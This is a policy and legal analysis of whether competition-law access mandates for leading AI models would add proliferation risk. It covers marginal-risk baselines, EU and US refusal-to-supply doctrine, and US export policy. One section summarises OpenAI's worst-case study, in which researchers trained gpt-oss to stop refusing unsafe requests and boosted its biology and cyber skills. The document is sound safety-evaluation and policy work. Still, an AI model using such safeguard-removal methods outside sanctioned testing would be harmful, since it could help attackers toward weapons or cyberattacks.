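# Competition access mandates and the marginal proliferation risk of leading AI models

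## Access mandates and the argument against them at the frontier

An access mandate is a legal order or rule that requires a firm to let others use its AI model, in order to promote competition. In *AI Neutrality*, a policy blueprint from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) point out that English courts have held inns to a duty of equal treatment since at least the fourteenth century, and that American regulators later put similar duties on the telephone network and broadband providers. Whether to impose such duties has become a question again because a handful of companies now build the most capable AI models and a great many others build products on top of them.

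One safety objection to such a mandate is that some of a model's abilities could help a person mount a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. The models that rivals would most like opened are also the most capable.

### Models, weights and dominant firms

ChatGPT consists of an application that people type into and a model that produces the answers. The model combines an algorithm with a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, which determine its output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run or alter the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

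The developer of a closed model keeps the weights to itself. Other firms pay to send requests to the developer's servers and get answers back through a programming interface, or API. API access lets the developer monitor use of the model and cut off customers. But a customer can still transfer some of the model's abilities to another model by training it on saved answers, which engineers call distillation.

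An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes the effects of releasing weights this way. Users can adapt the model much more freely and can train away the developer's safeguards. They can also run it on their own hardware, where by default the developer can't monitor its use. Nobody can recall copies once they have been downloaded.

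The open-weight frontier is the set of the most capable models that anyone can download at a given date. A closed model's lead is how far it is ahead of that frontier, in months or benchmark points. Any ordinary customer can buy access to a closed model on general sale (a general-sale model). A withheld model goes only to users the developer selects, or to nobody outside the company, and the same is true of a less restricted version of a model on sale. Anthropic's Claude Mythos was a withheld model in May 2026. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reported that the company had limited it to government agencies and a select group of mainly American firms, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase.

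Competition law puts extra duties on a dominant firm, roughly one with enough market power to act independently of its competitors. Market share is a common first indication of dominance. In digital markets, authorities also consider the firm's control of data and whether it could let the quality of its service decline. A firm may lawfully be dominant as long as it does not abuse its position. Zapata Sevilla (2024), in *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets*, explains that Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union already treats refusing to supply an essential input as an abuse, so existing rules could in principle cover a developer that denied rivals access to its model. He assumed dominance for the sake of the analysis because the market was too young in 2024 to show that any developer was dominant.

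Newer figures show a concentrated market but don't show whether any single firm dominates it. In *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026), France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, studied AI agents, software that plans and carries out tasks with some autonomy. It put the combined share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at more than 84% of the world market in May 2026, and listed access to a generative model among the three main resources that agent makers need.

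There have already been disputes over that resource. Windsurf, a start-up with an AI coding tool, relied on Claude models from Anthropic, which also sold a coding tool. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf. Less than a month later, Ramzanali and Rajan recount, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would end the start-up's API access to some of those models. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told a conference, "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI."

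### What a mandate could require

An order to "share the model" could mean quite different things, and they leave the developer with very different amounts of control.

The mildest access mandate requires developers to offer API access on equal terms, while the model stays on their servers. Ramzanali and Rajan have drafted a statute of this kind. It would forbid unreasonable discrimination among similarly situated customers in price, speed, reliability and available model versions, with exceptions for sanctioned entities and for misuse that creates security risks. Developers could still monitor traffic and close abusive accounts.

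A court could instead order the developer to license the weights to named rivals. Each licensee would then run the model on machines it chose and could retrain it. The developer could write restrictions into the contract and sue over a breach, but it could no longer see requests as they came in or switch the model off. The weights would stay secret only if every licensee kept the files safe. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's release of its LLaMA 1 model in March 2023 to show how hard it is to enforce limits on who uses a set of weights. Zapata Sevilla mentions compulsory licences only briefly, along with other scholars' caution that they may be unjustified because alternative models exist.

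An order to release the weights publicly would go furthest. If an appeal court later struck it down, people would still have their copies and could keep sharing them directly with one another. None of the sources read proposes that a competition authority order this, but it is still relevant because a leak of licensed weights would have the same result.

### What authorities have ordered so far

A few searches up to 4 December 2026 found no court or regulator that had ordered access to a leading AI model or its weights. They did find orders that open up access to other things AI companies need.

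In July 2026 the European Commission used the Digital Markets Act, the EU's rulebook for the largest online platforms, to make Google open its search data to competitors, including OpenAI, and to open 11 features of its Android operating system (The News International, *Google ordered to open search data to AI rivals under EU rules*, 2026). The Commission also acted against Meta, which had banned rival AI assistants from WhatsApp and then introduced fees for them. Its interim order requires Meta to restore the earlier conditions, including free service messages, for up to three years while the investigation runs (MLex, *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). The competition scholar Schrepel notes in *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)* (2026) that no earlier Commission order under Article 102 had set a price of zero. The order is a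 strong access remedy, but it gives rival assistants a channel for reaching users, and they still supply their own models.

American courts have been more restrained with Google. In September 2026, a federal judge declined to break up its advertising-technology business and instead imposed rules of conduct, including integration with an open-source bidding standard, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The French document on AI agents is an opinion and does not require anyone to supply anything.

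When the dispute was over access to a model itself, the companies settled it between themselves. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had bought, because it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service. In early December the two companies reached a new agreement with stronger protections over the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs. The Reuters story, published in The Standard as *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), mentions no order from any authority.

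Governments have intervened over Mythos, though for security reasons, and the American interventions were meant to narrow access. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House asked Anthropic not to expand access further. The Commission wanted access for the EU's cybersecurity agency, but on 1 July 2026 it confirmed that an invitation from Anthropic had not yet led to any, following a US export ban, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

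AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* describes an analysis in ProMarket, which argued that giving the members of one consortium exclusive access to Mythos could breach Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American ban on agreements that restrain trade. That theory concerns an arrangement among firms, which is a different kind of case from a refusal to supply a rival.

### The argument in six premises

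Because there is no order to examine, the argument against access mandates at the frontier has to rely on general claims about law, markets and models. It has six premises.

1. The danger of giving people access to a model is what that access adds to what they can already get.
2. Competition law compels access where rivals lack a substitute for the model.
3. A model without a substitute is ahead of the open-weight frontier.
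4. A lead in general capability brings a lead in hazardous capability, meaning abilities that could help cause severe harm, chiefly in cyberattack or in biological and chemical weapons.
5. An order gives people access that they would otherwise lack, for long enough to matter.
6. The gain to competition is also largest where the model is furthest ahead.

Marginal risk, the risk that access adds to what would exist without it, is therefore highest where a mandate would matter most.

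An order opening a model no better than the best one anyone can download would give a would-be attacker nothing new, and it would do little for rivals, who could already download an equivalent. If the model is a year ahead of anything downloadable, rivals have a stronger legal claim and more to gain because they can't get anything like it elsewhere, but according to the argument, neither can an attacker.

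The third premise provides most of the link between the competition and proliferation arguments. Lawyers ask whether a rival has a substitute, and people worried about proliferation (the spread of hazardous capabilities to people who did not have them) ask whether an attacker has one. A good enough open-weight model would be a substitute for both. If none exists, competition law has its strongest grounds for ordering access, and the order would release something that was not already available.

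The fifth premise is needed because a gap in capability does not by itself make an order dangerous. If the developer already sells the same model to anyone with a credit card, opening it to a few rivals would change little. The same is true if open-weight models catch up before the order takes effect. The order adds a real risk only if it gives the model to people who would otherwise have had to wait more than a few weeks for a comparable one.

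If the six premises hold, the marginal risk of opening a model and the gain to competition are both small when the model's lead is near zero, and both rise as the lead grows. The premises don't establish which is larger at any given lead, so a regulator could accept all six and still order access to the most advanced model on the market, judging the gain worth the risk. But the regulator would have to expect the large gains and the large risks to come from opening the same models.

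None of the sources consulted makes this argument in full. The idea of judging danger by what is added comes from the debate over open-weight models, where Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk as the extent to which such models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that posed by closed models or existing technology such as web search. The argument applies that definition to access mandates. Kapoor and colleagues also say that more capable models are likely to bring both new market opportunities and greater potential for misuse. This comes close to combining premises 4 and 6, though the remark is about capability in general. Their work also supports the "long enough" condition in premise 5, at least for weights, since weights can't be recalled once released.

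The claims about substitutes come from competition scholars. Zapata Sevilla expects conflicts over access if the market tips towards one proprietary model, but says this reasoning does not apply where viable alternatives exist. Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek foresee more competition behind the frontier than at it, and Zapata Sevilla infers from their work that less capable models are less likely to cause access problems. He too wants the law to be slow to compel access, but his reason is to preserve developers' incentive to keep investing in better models. Ramzanali and Rajan want access to be easier, partly because they worry that even a temporary lead could let a firm collect a monopolist's rewards.

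The proposal in these works that comes closest to the full argument supports the opposite conclusion. The EU's AI Act has a special category for highly capable general-purpose models "with systemic risks", whose developers must evaluate them, track severe incidents and protect them against cyberattack. Tekla Emborg and Jacob Schaal, whose idea Zapata Sevilla discusses, suggest using that category as a proxy for market power, so that models in it would also be subject to special duties aimed at market concentration. Zapata Sevilla finds no legal basis for reading the category that way, but calls it a reasonable, if imperfect, proxy. Emborg and Schaal rely on much the same overlap that the argument asserts, between the models that carry the most risk and those that confer the most market power, but they use it to identify the firms that competition policy should bind.

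## Marginal risk and its baselines

Under the first premise, what counts is the danger that access adds. If R₁ is the harm to expect in a year with the access, and R₀ the harm to expect in the same year without it, then

marginal risk = R₁ − R₀

R₀, the baseline, and R₁ are both expected values, calculated by multiplying the number of attacks likely to succeed by the damage a typical one does. A model that could help someone do terrible damage may still have a marginal risk (R₁ − R₀) close to zero, because R₀ is nearly as high as R₁. Marginal risk can also be negative, because defenders get access too and may use it to repair more weaknesses than attackers exploit.

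The subtraction is hard to dispute, but people disagree about what belongs in R₀ and whether it makes sense to judge each release on its own.

### Six steps and one cyber case

Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for estimating the marginal risk of open-weight models, which they adapted from the way computer-security specialists analyse threats. The analyst should:

1. name the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would misuse the model;
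2. describe the risk that exists without open-weight models;
3. describe the defences that exist without them;
4. look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, given those defences;
5. ask how easily defenders could respond to whatever is new;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

Steps 2 and 3 give the baseline, and step 4 subtracts it. Step 5 matters because defenders adapt, so harm in the first month after a release may be a poor predictor of harm a year later.

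One of the cases examined was automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find flaws in other software. The attackers could be lone hackers, small groups or government-backed teams. In 2024 they already had many tools, including fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs to make it fail, and Metasploit, a free kit for testing whether a system can be broken into. They also had an inherent advantage, because an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to close them all. Defenders protected their systems in layers, ran the same tools on their own code and paid bounties to outsiders who reported flaws.

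For step 4, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated this work with open-weight models. They also doubted that closed models were much safer here. A request to find a flaw may well come from the owner of the software, so a developer monitoring its API can't easily tell a legitimate user from an attacker. Defenders could also add language models to their tools, and researchers had already used them to extend the coverage of a popular fuzzing program. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low.

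That judgment was about the models of February 2024. It depended on three assumptions: defenders would keep better access to the best tools than attackers had, they would spend money on using them, and more capable models would not shift the advantage sharply towards attackers. The first and third might not hold if an order opened up a model much more capable than any available for download, so the 2024 judgment doesn't apply to such an order.

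Using the six steps, Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk in sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open-weight image models let non-experts target a particular person and users could easily remove any guardrails. They also checked seven published studies of misuse against the framework and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies did not establish a marginal risk, though the risk might still exist.

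Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework offers no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its marginal risk, which is an important gap for a competition authority. The framework also covers only the kinds of harm that someone has already identified.

### Three baselines and a worked example

Kapoor and colleagues let the analyst choose a baseline other than the present world, even a hypothetical one. Three baselines for judging a release are common in the debate: a world without AI, in which attackers have search engines, textbooks and ordinary hacking tools; the open-weight models people have already downloaded; and the closed models they can reach through an API.

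An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the choice of baseline. A court is considering whether to order a developer to license a model's weights to rivals, and it assumes, as a worst case, that the weights will leak. Each of 1,000 would-be attackers makes one attempt a year.

| What the attackers can use | Chance of success | Successful attacks a year | Attacks that the leaked weights would add |
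| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 1% | 10 | 40 |
| The best open-weight model | 3% | 30 | 20 |
| The closed model through its API | 4.5% | 45 | 5 |
| The leaked weights, with safeguards trained away | 5% | 50 | |

Suppose the court will tolerate up to 10 additional successful attacks a year. For the same model, the court would refuse the order if it compared the leaked weights with no AI or with the best open-weight model, but would grant the order if it compared them with the API.

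By definition, R₀ describes the world without the order, where each attacker uses the best tool within reach. That world already has AI models, so the first row is not the right baseline here, though it is still useful for measuring how much risk AI has added altogether. If attackers do get a 4.5% success rate through the API, R₀ is 45 and the order adds 5.

But this holds only if attackers can buy API access and the developer's safeguards are weak. With strong safeguards, an attacker using the API might succeed only 2% of the time. Attackers would then do better with the open-weight model, R₀ would drop to 30, and the order would add 20. The same happens if the developer withholds the model from them. The analyst therefore has to find out how well the API's safeguards work. Kapoor and colleagues make a related point when they warn against assuming that closed models are safe.

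The most capable open-weight models are the natural baseline for a withheld model. For a general-sale model, the right baseline depends on how much of its hazardous capability attackers can already extract through the API. That baseline may also differ between attackers, because a skilled attacker can get past safeguards that stop a novice. A careful analyst would subtract the baseline risk separately for each group of attackers and add up the results.

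The baseline R₀ rises each time somebody releases a better open-weight model, so the marginal risk of opening a given closed model falls. How quickly it falls depends on the size of the closed model's lead.

### Marginal risk in American policy

The American government adopted this way of thinking in July 2024, in a report on open-weight models that President Biden had requested from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department. The NTIA received 332 public comments, and commenters generally agreed that marginal risk was a suitable framework.

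NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) combines the baselines. The agency counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technology such as search engines or from lesser AI models, and additional to the risk from weights already released. It included the last condition because a restriction can do little about weights that people have already copied. On a strict reading, the risk from a release has to exceed every baseline, and the marginal risk is the smallest of the differences, which would be 5 attacks in the invented example. Because it uses the smallest difference, a test of this kind leans towards release.

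NTIA concluded that the evidence was insufficient either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out permanently. Part of the difficulty was that researchers mostly study models that have already been released, so their work can establish R₀ but can't measure how much risk an unreleased model would add.

In its *Recommendations*, NTIA urged the government to watch the leading closed models as an early sign of what open-weight models would later be able to do. It also wanted officials to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. This lead is measured in months, and it is the time policymakers have to prepare. An order to publish a leading model's weights would shorten the runway to however long the order took to carry out.

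NTIA qualified its method by warning that the existence of unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute another equally unsafe one. A marginal risk of zero is a good reason not to treat open-weight models more strictly than similar systems, but it doesn't make a model safe.

The US export rule of January 2025 came closer to turning the first premise into law. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced AI models to any foreign destination. It thought the danger of theft or diversion might be greatest for the most advanced models. It cited NTIA's report in deciding not to require a licence for open-weight models, and it placed no new limits on API access.

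According to the law firm WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), the rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the most powerful published model, as measured by the number of computing operations used in training. Another law firm, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, says this exemption applied even to models above the rule's general threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A developer that needed a licence to export a model's weights might therefore stop needing one once somebody else published a more powerful model.

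Training operations are a rough measure of capability, though. NTIA had pointed out that Meta's Llama 3 8B beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks, and warned that any numerical measure might become outdated. The exemption was never tested in practice. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that BIS announced it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce the requirements due to take effect on 15 May 2025.

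More recently, the Trump administration has drawn up a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release, which the White House does not plan to publish. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported in August that the framework exempted open-weight models, though officials told the industry they were considering extending it to cover them. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration may want more American open-weight models after a stir over Chinese ones, so the exemption is not good evidence that it found the marginal risk of open-weight models to be low.

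### OpenAI's test of its own open-weight model

OpenAI applied the method in detail in August 2025, when it was deciding whether to release the open-weight model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied how dangerous a determined attacker could make the model. They assumed the attacker had technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and could train the model further but not build one like it from scratch.

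They then took the role of the attacker. They first trained gpt-oss to refuse almost no unsafe requests while preserving its general abilities. To make it more dangerous in biology, they trained it to research questions with a web browser. The training material included expert data, as well as laboratory protocols in which gpt-oss had to find mistakes inserted by another model. For cyberattacks, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a system or cracks a code to find a hidden string.

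The researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. On their four main biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but on most of the tests another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss without a browser. In further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the altered versions did about as well as o3 on average and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with browsing.

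The cyber training achieved little. The altered model scored below o3 on every test, and no model could complete an attack on the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the failures to weaknesses in general skills, such as a tendency to waste time on slow commands, which further cyberattack training did not fix.

The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount to the biological capabilities already available but would not advance them significantly, and OpenAI released it. The company was judging its own product, and the comparison with rival open-weight models probably overstated what gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not give those models the same hostile training and so underestimated what attackers could already do with them. The closed baseline in biology was a version of o3 without refusals, which the researchers used as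 an upper limit on what an attacker could get by tricking the public version. That comparison understates what gpt-oss would add for an attacker who fell short of the limit.

### The same comparison ahead of the frontier

The case for releasing gpt-oss was that similar models were already available. OpenAI could not have made this argument for its best closed models. Wallace and colleagues note that the company was treating ChatGPT Agent as having reached OpenAI's "High" level in biology, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. They placed o3 below that level and the altered gpt-oss, on the whole, at or below o3. If OpenAI had been deciding whether to publish the weights behind ChatGPT Agent, a comparison with the same three open-weight rivals would have counted against release.

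Marginal risk has mostly helped defenders of open-weight models, because most of those models have been behind the closed frontier and subtracting the baseline risk leaves a small number. Anyone who relies on that result also has to accept the result for a model that is ahead. The American export rule applied the same reasoning to both cases. BIS did not control open-weight models or weaker closed ones, because comparable weights were already public, but it did control the more capable closed models. This does not prove that R₁ rises with general capability, which is a separate premise, but if it does, the marginal risk of opening a model grows with its lead.

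*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) uses the comparison both to tighten and to relax safety measures. Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, developed the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. The framework reserves the most intensive testing, outside audits and continued monitoring for open-weight releases that exceed the closed frontier. Releases level with the frontier require standard evaluations and shared safety guidance, and those well behind it require only lighter measures. Z.AI has an obvious interest in light treatment of models behind the frontier, which makes its support for strict treatment of models ahead of it more persuasive.

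These levels are awkward to apply to an access mandate because the leading firm's best model is the closed frontier. If the model counts as part of its own baseline, an order to publish its weights produces a release that matches the frontier and needs only the middle level of scrutiny. If the baseline includes only other models, the release is ahead of all of them and needs the most scrutiny. The invented example suggests that the model belongs in its own baseline to the extent that attackers can already use it, so a withheld model should be left out.

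Tse and colleagues also recommend measuring R₁ in the worst case, by asking what a well-resourced group could get out of the weights after retraining them. Once a professional team has removed the safeguards and shared its version, anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it, even if they couldn't do the retraining themselves. The estimate for a mandate to license weights to a few respectable firms therefore has to include what the most skilled outsider would do with a leaked copy and then share.

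### When small increases add up

The main criticism of marginal reasoning is that many small increases can add up to a large one. Tse and colleagues, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, note that each release can look acceptable by itself while the total risk grows substantially. Wallace and colleagues worried that, under their own method, a series of open-weight releases could make dangerous capabilities available to everyone without a clear jump at any single release.

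The court in the invented example could make this mistake. It starts with a baseline of 30 successful attacks a year, the figure for the best open-weight model, and allows any one order to add up to 10. Over several years it grants five orders, each opening a new model that leaks and adds 8 attacks a year. Every order passes the test because the baseline includes the models that have already leaked, but together the five orders raise successful attacks from 30 to 70 a year.

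Developers could produce the same effect through their own safety policies. Suppose a policy contains a competitor clause, which lets the developer relax a safeguard once a rival has released a comparable system without one. The marginal-risk argument for this is that the safeguard no longer prevents much, because attackers can use the rival's system instead. But if the rival has a similar clause, each relaxation gives the other developer grounds to relax further. A model opened by court order could start this process as easily as one released voluntarily.

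One reply is to add an absolute threshold, a level of danger at which release stops regardless of what other models are available. Wallace and colleagues want developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, and Tse and colleagues would suspend the release of any model that crosses certain "red lines" in areas like cyberattack and biological threats. If the court had set a ceiling of 60 successful attacks a year, it would have granted the first three orders, bringing the total to 54, and refused the fourth.

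Another option is to limit the total increase from a fixed starting date. If the court allowed no more than 20 attacks above the original 30, it would grant two orders, bringing the total to 46, and refuse the third. Tse and colleagues propose a looser approach, in which developers periodically review whether the accumulated growth in capability has changed the level at which they should release.

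Both replies have drawbacks. An absolute threshold can block a release that adds no risk because attackers already have an equally dangerous model. Refusing access then protects nobody and still leaves rivals without it. A cumulative limit avoids that problem but is hard to administer. Much of the increase in risk will come from developers who publish weights voluntarily, some of them in other countries, and they could use up the whole allowance before a competition authority issues its first order. The authority would then have to refuse any order that added even a little risk, or apply the limit only to its own orders, which would leave the total unlimited.

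The criticism affects some mandates more than others. If an open-weight model already matches the one that an order would open, the order adds no risk, however many such orders there are. If the model is far ahead, comparing it with the baseline once is enough to show the danger. Accumulation matters most for models slightly ahead of the open-weight frontier, because orders to open them pass a test applied to each order separately but may fail one applied to the whole series. Accumulation is also a bigger problem for weights than for API access. Published weights raise the baseline permanently, while closing an API lowers it again, at least if nobody has copied the model's abilities through distillation in the meantime.

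The first premise therefore needs amending so that an authority counts both the risk an order adds and the risk that earlier orders and releases have added. This broadens the argument against mandates somewhat, to include models with a small lead.

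## Which models competition law would open

The argument's second premise is that competition law compels access where rivals lack a substitute for the model. One European test closely matches that premise. Under a looser European test, a rival can win access to something it could manage without. American courts look mainly at whether the dominant firm used to deal with the rival and then stopped. Which models an authority could open therefore depends on the test it applies. The leading cases are about newspapers, ski lifts and car dashboards, so applying them to AI models involves some guesswork.

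### Inputs that a rival can't do without

The strict European test comes from a dispute over newspaper delivery. Oscar Bronner, the publisher of a small Austrian daily, wanted to use the home-delivery network of Mediaprint, a much larger publisher. In 1998 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that refusing Bronner access would not be abusive. Bronner could still post its papers to readers or sell them in shops and kiosks, even if that was less convenient. It also could not rely on being too small to afford its own network. It would have had to show that a second network would be uneconomic even for a publisher with a circulation like Mediaprint's.

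The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026) limit this test to an input that a dominant firm developed solely for its own use. An input can be almost anything a rival needs for its product, including infrastructure, data and intellectual property. To establish an abuse, an authority has to show that the refusal could eliminate all effective competition from the rival, and that the input is indispensable for competing in a downstream market. For an AI model, that would be a market for products built on such models. An input is indispensable only if:

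1. duplicating it is not realistic and viable, for physical, technical, legal or economic reasons;
2. the rival can't get an equivalent from anyone else;
3. the rival needs it to enter the market or to remain there viably.

An actual or potential substitute normally defeats the claim, even if it would serve the rival less well.

The guidelines replaced guidance from 2009, as the European Commission's *Application of Article 102 TFEU* records. They took effect 30 days after their official publication on 9 September, according to White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines*. They don't bind national courts, and the EU's courts can reject the Commission's reading of the law.

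A start-up that sells a coding tool and wants access to a leading developer's model would have trouble meeting all three conditions. It may be far too small to train such a model itself, but the test under Bronner is whether a firm of the developer's size could, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have. If one of them refuses, the start-up can try to buy access to a similar model from the other two. It might even survive on a weaker open-weight model.

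The claim would be much stronger if one developer got so far ahead that customers stopped buying products built on other developers' models. Even then, the Commission would consider how long other firms would need to duplicate the model. It would be less likely to order access to a model that competitors could match in four months than to one they couldn't match for three years.

A group of developers might all refuse the start-up access, each pointing to the others as substitutes. An authority could try to show that the developers were collectively dominant, a finding the guidelines allow for firms connected by contracts or tacit coordination. That case would be harder to prove than one against a single dominant firm.

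Weights are harder to obtain under this test than API access. A company that builds applications can usually run them through an API, so an available API is a substitute for the weights. A company that wants the weights to develop a competing model has a different problem, because the Commission's test is about downstream competition and this company wants to compete in the developer's own market.

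If the input is intellectual property, the claimant usually also has to show that the refusal limits technical development, for example by preventing a new product that consumers may want. A claimant that only wants to duplicate the owner's product will fail. The Commission draws this requirement from three cases. In *Magill* (1995), broadcasters had used copyright in their programme listings to block a weekly guide covering all the channels, which none of them offered. *IMS Health* (2004) concerned a map of sales zones that had become the usual way to report German drug sales. In *Microsoft* (2007), the EU's General Court upheld an order to give makers of server software the technical information their products needed to work with Windows.

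A firm that wanted to sell a near-copy of ChatGPT would therefore probably lose, while one with a new kind of medical or engineering tool would have a better chance. This extra condition may not apply to AI models, though. Zapata Sevilla notes a suggestion that models may not qualify for intellectual property protection, because originality and authorship are hard to establish.

### The rival's substitutes and the attacker's

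Indispensability and marginal risk both depend on what else is available. If M is the capability of the model, S that of the rival's best substitute, and T that of the attacker's best tool, then

rival's gap = M − S

attacker's gap = M − T

A good enough open-weight model makes both gaps small, but S and T can differ because an established company and a criminal have different choices. The scores below are invented.

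| Situation | M | S | T | Rival's gap | Attacker's gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer withholds its model, but a competing developer sells a similar one | 100 | 96 | 84 | 4 | 16 |
| The developer withholds its model, and the next best is an open-weight model | 100 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| The developer sells its model to everyone except the rival, and the next best is an open-weight model | 100 | 80 | 95 | 20 | 5 |

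When a competing developer sells a similar model, the rival has an excellent substitute. An attacker can sign up for that model too, but its safeguards prevent him from using its full capabilities, so he gets only 84 from it. The rival's claim would fail because the model it requested is not indispensable, which would prevent a dangerous order. Three developers hold most of the market, so this situation seems closer to present conditions than the other two.

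The argument against mandates applies best when one developer is far ahead of all others and withholds its model. Both gaps are then 20, so the rival's claim to access is strongest in the same case where the marginal risk is greatest.

If the developer sells to everyone except the rival, the rival's gap is still 20 points, but an attacker can already buy access, so the attacker's gap is only the 5 points that the safeguards block. The rival has a strong case for access, and reopening the API to the rival would add little danger. Ordering the developer to share the weights would be more dangerous, because anyone who obtained a leaked copy could gain those last 5 points.

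The third premise, that a model without a substitute is ahead of the open-weight frontier, holds in this example. In both situations where the rival has no good substitute, the model is 20 points ahead of any downloadable model. But the withheld model with a close competitor is also 20 points ahead, and the strict test would leave it closed. A lead over the open-weight frontier is therefore necessary but not sufficient for indispensability.

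### Inputs built for other firms

A rival doesn't always have to prove that access is indispensable. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) concerned JuicePass, an app for finding and reserving charging stations for electric cars. Its maker, Enel, had asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto, which displays phone apps on a car's built-in screen. Google refused, and the Italian competition authority fined it more than €102 million.

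Google argued that JuicePass didn't need Android Auto to compete. According to the law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2025), Google had evidence that drivers were using JuicePass more, and were also using competing apps that had no access to Android Auto. That would have been a good defence under Bronner, which requires access to be indispensable. The Court held that this condition didn't apply, because Google had developed the platform intending to let other companies use it. Even while the app was growing without access, a refusal could be abusive if access would make the app more attractive to consumers and the refusal could hinder competition.

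The Commission's guidelines extend this reasoning from platforms to inputs in general. Under them, a dominant firm may commit an abuse if it develops an input for others to use and then denies or restricts access for one or more of them. It may also do so by disrupting supply to existing customers who compete with it, if their orders are ordinary and they follow normal commercial practice. Slow replies to access requests and unfair terms can also count. The authority still has to prove that the firm is dominant and that its conduct departs from normal competition and can exclude rivals. Exclusion is more likely when the input is important, so the availability of substitutes is still relevant evidence.

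An API for a model on general sale is a strong candidate for this looser treatment, because developers build such APIs for other firms to use in their products. Zapata Sevilla had already argued that general-purpose models were becoming platforms that connect application makers with users. A coding company that lost API access, as Windsurf did, could rely on the Android Auto judgment and would not have to show that no other model met its needs. It would still have to show that the supplier was dominant, and it is far from certain that any of the leading developers is.

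A developer can argue that it built the API for customers but kept the underlying weights for its own use, so the strict test would apply to the weights. If courts accepted that distinction, the easier route would lead to API access, the milder form, rather than access to the weights.

A model that its developer has never supplied to anyone also falls under the strict test, and the lack of any existing trade in it wouldn't prevent a claim. The Commission says, citing *IMS Health*, that a potential market is enough if there are would-be buyers. Models supplied to a few selected customers are harder to classify. An excluded rival could argue that the developer built the model for other firms and was restricting access for some of them. The developer would answer that it never intended to supply anyone else. If the rival's argument succeeded, the rival could claim access to one of the most capable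 models in existence even though it had an adequate substitute. The link between the legal claim and the open-weight frontier would then be much weaker than the second premise implies.

### The American duty to deal

Under American law, even a monopolist may generally choose its customers. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1985. Aspen Skiing ran three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and for years it had sold a joint ticket with Highlands, which ran the fourth. It ended the arrangement and then refused to sell tickets for its own mountains to Highlands, even at the full retail price. The Court upheld a verdict against Aspen Skiing because turning away these profitable sales showed that it was willing to give up short-term profit to weaken a rival.

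In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court kept that exception narrow. A customer of a competitor complained that Verizon had given the competitor poor access to its telephone network. A telecommunications statute required the access, but the Court refused to find a further duty in antitrust law. It described *Aspen Skiing* as at or near the limit of liability. Verizon had not ended any voluntary arrangement, and it did not otherwise sell the disputed services to the public. The Court also worried that forced sharing would reduce the incentive to build valuable infrastructure.

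A rival therefore has the strongest case in America if a developer has voluntarily and profitably sold it API access, then cuts it off while continuing to supply everyone else. OpenAI's announcement in August 2026 that it would stop supplying Cursor had some of these features, though OpenAI also gave a reason related to compliance with its terms. On the reasoning in *Trinko*, a rival would have very little chance of obtaining a model that the developer had always withheld, or weights it had never licensed, because there would be no earlier dealing. The American exception depends mostly on the firm's earlier conduct, so it could apply to a model only slightly better than one that is free to download.

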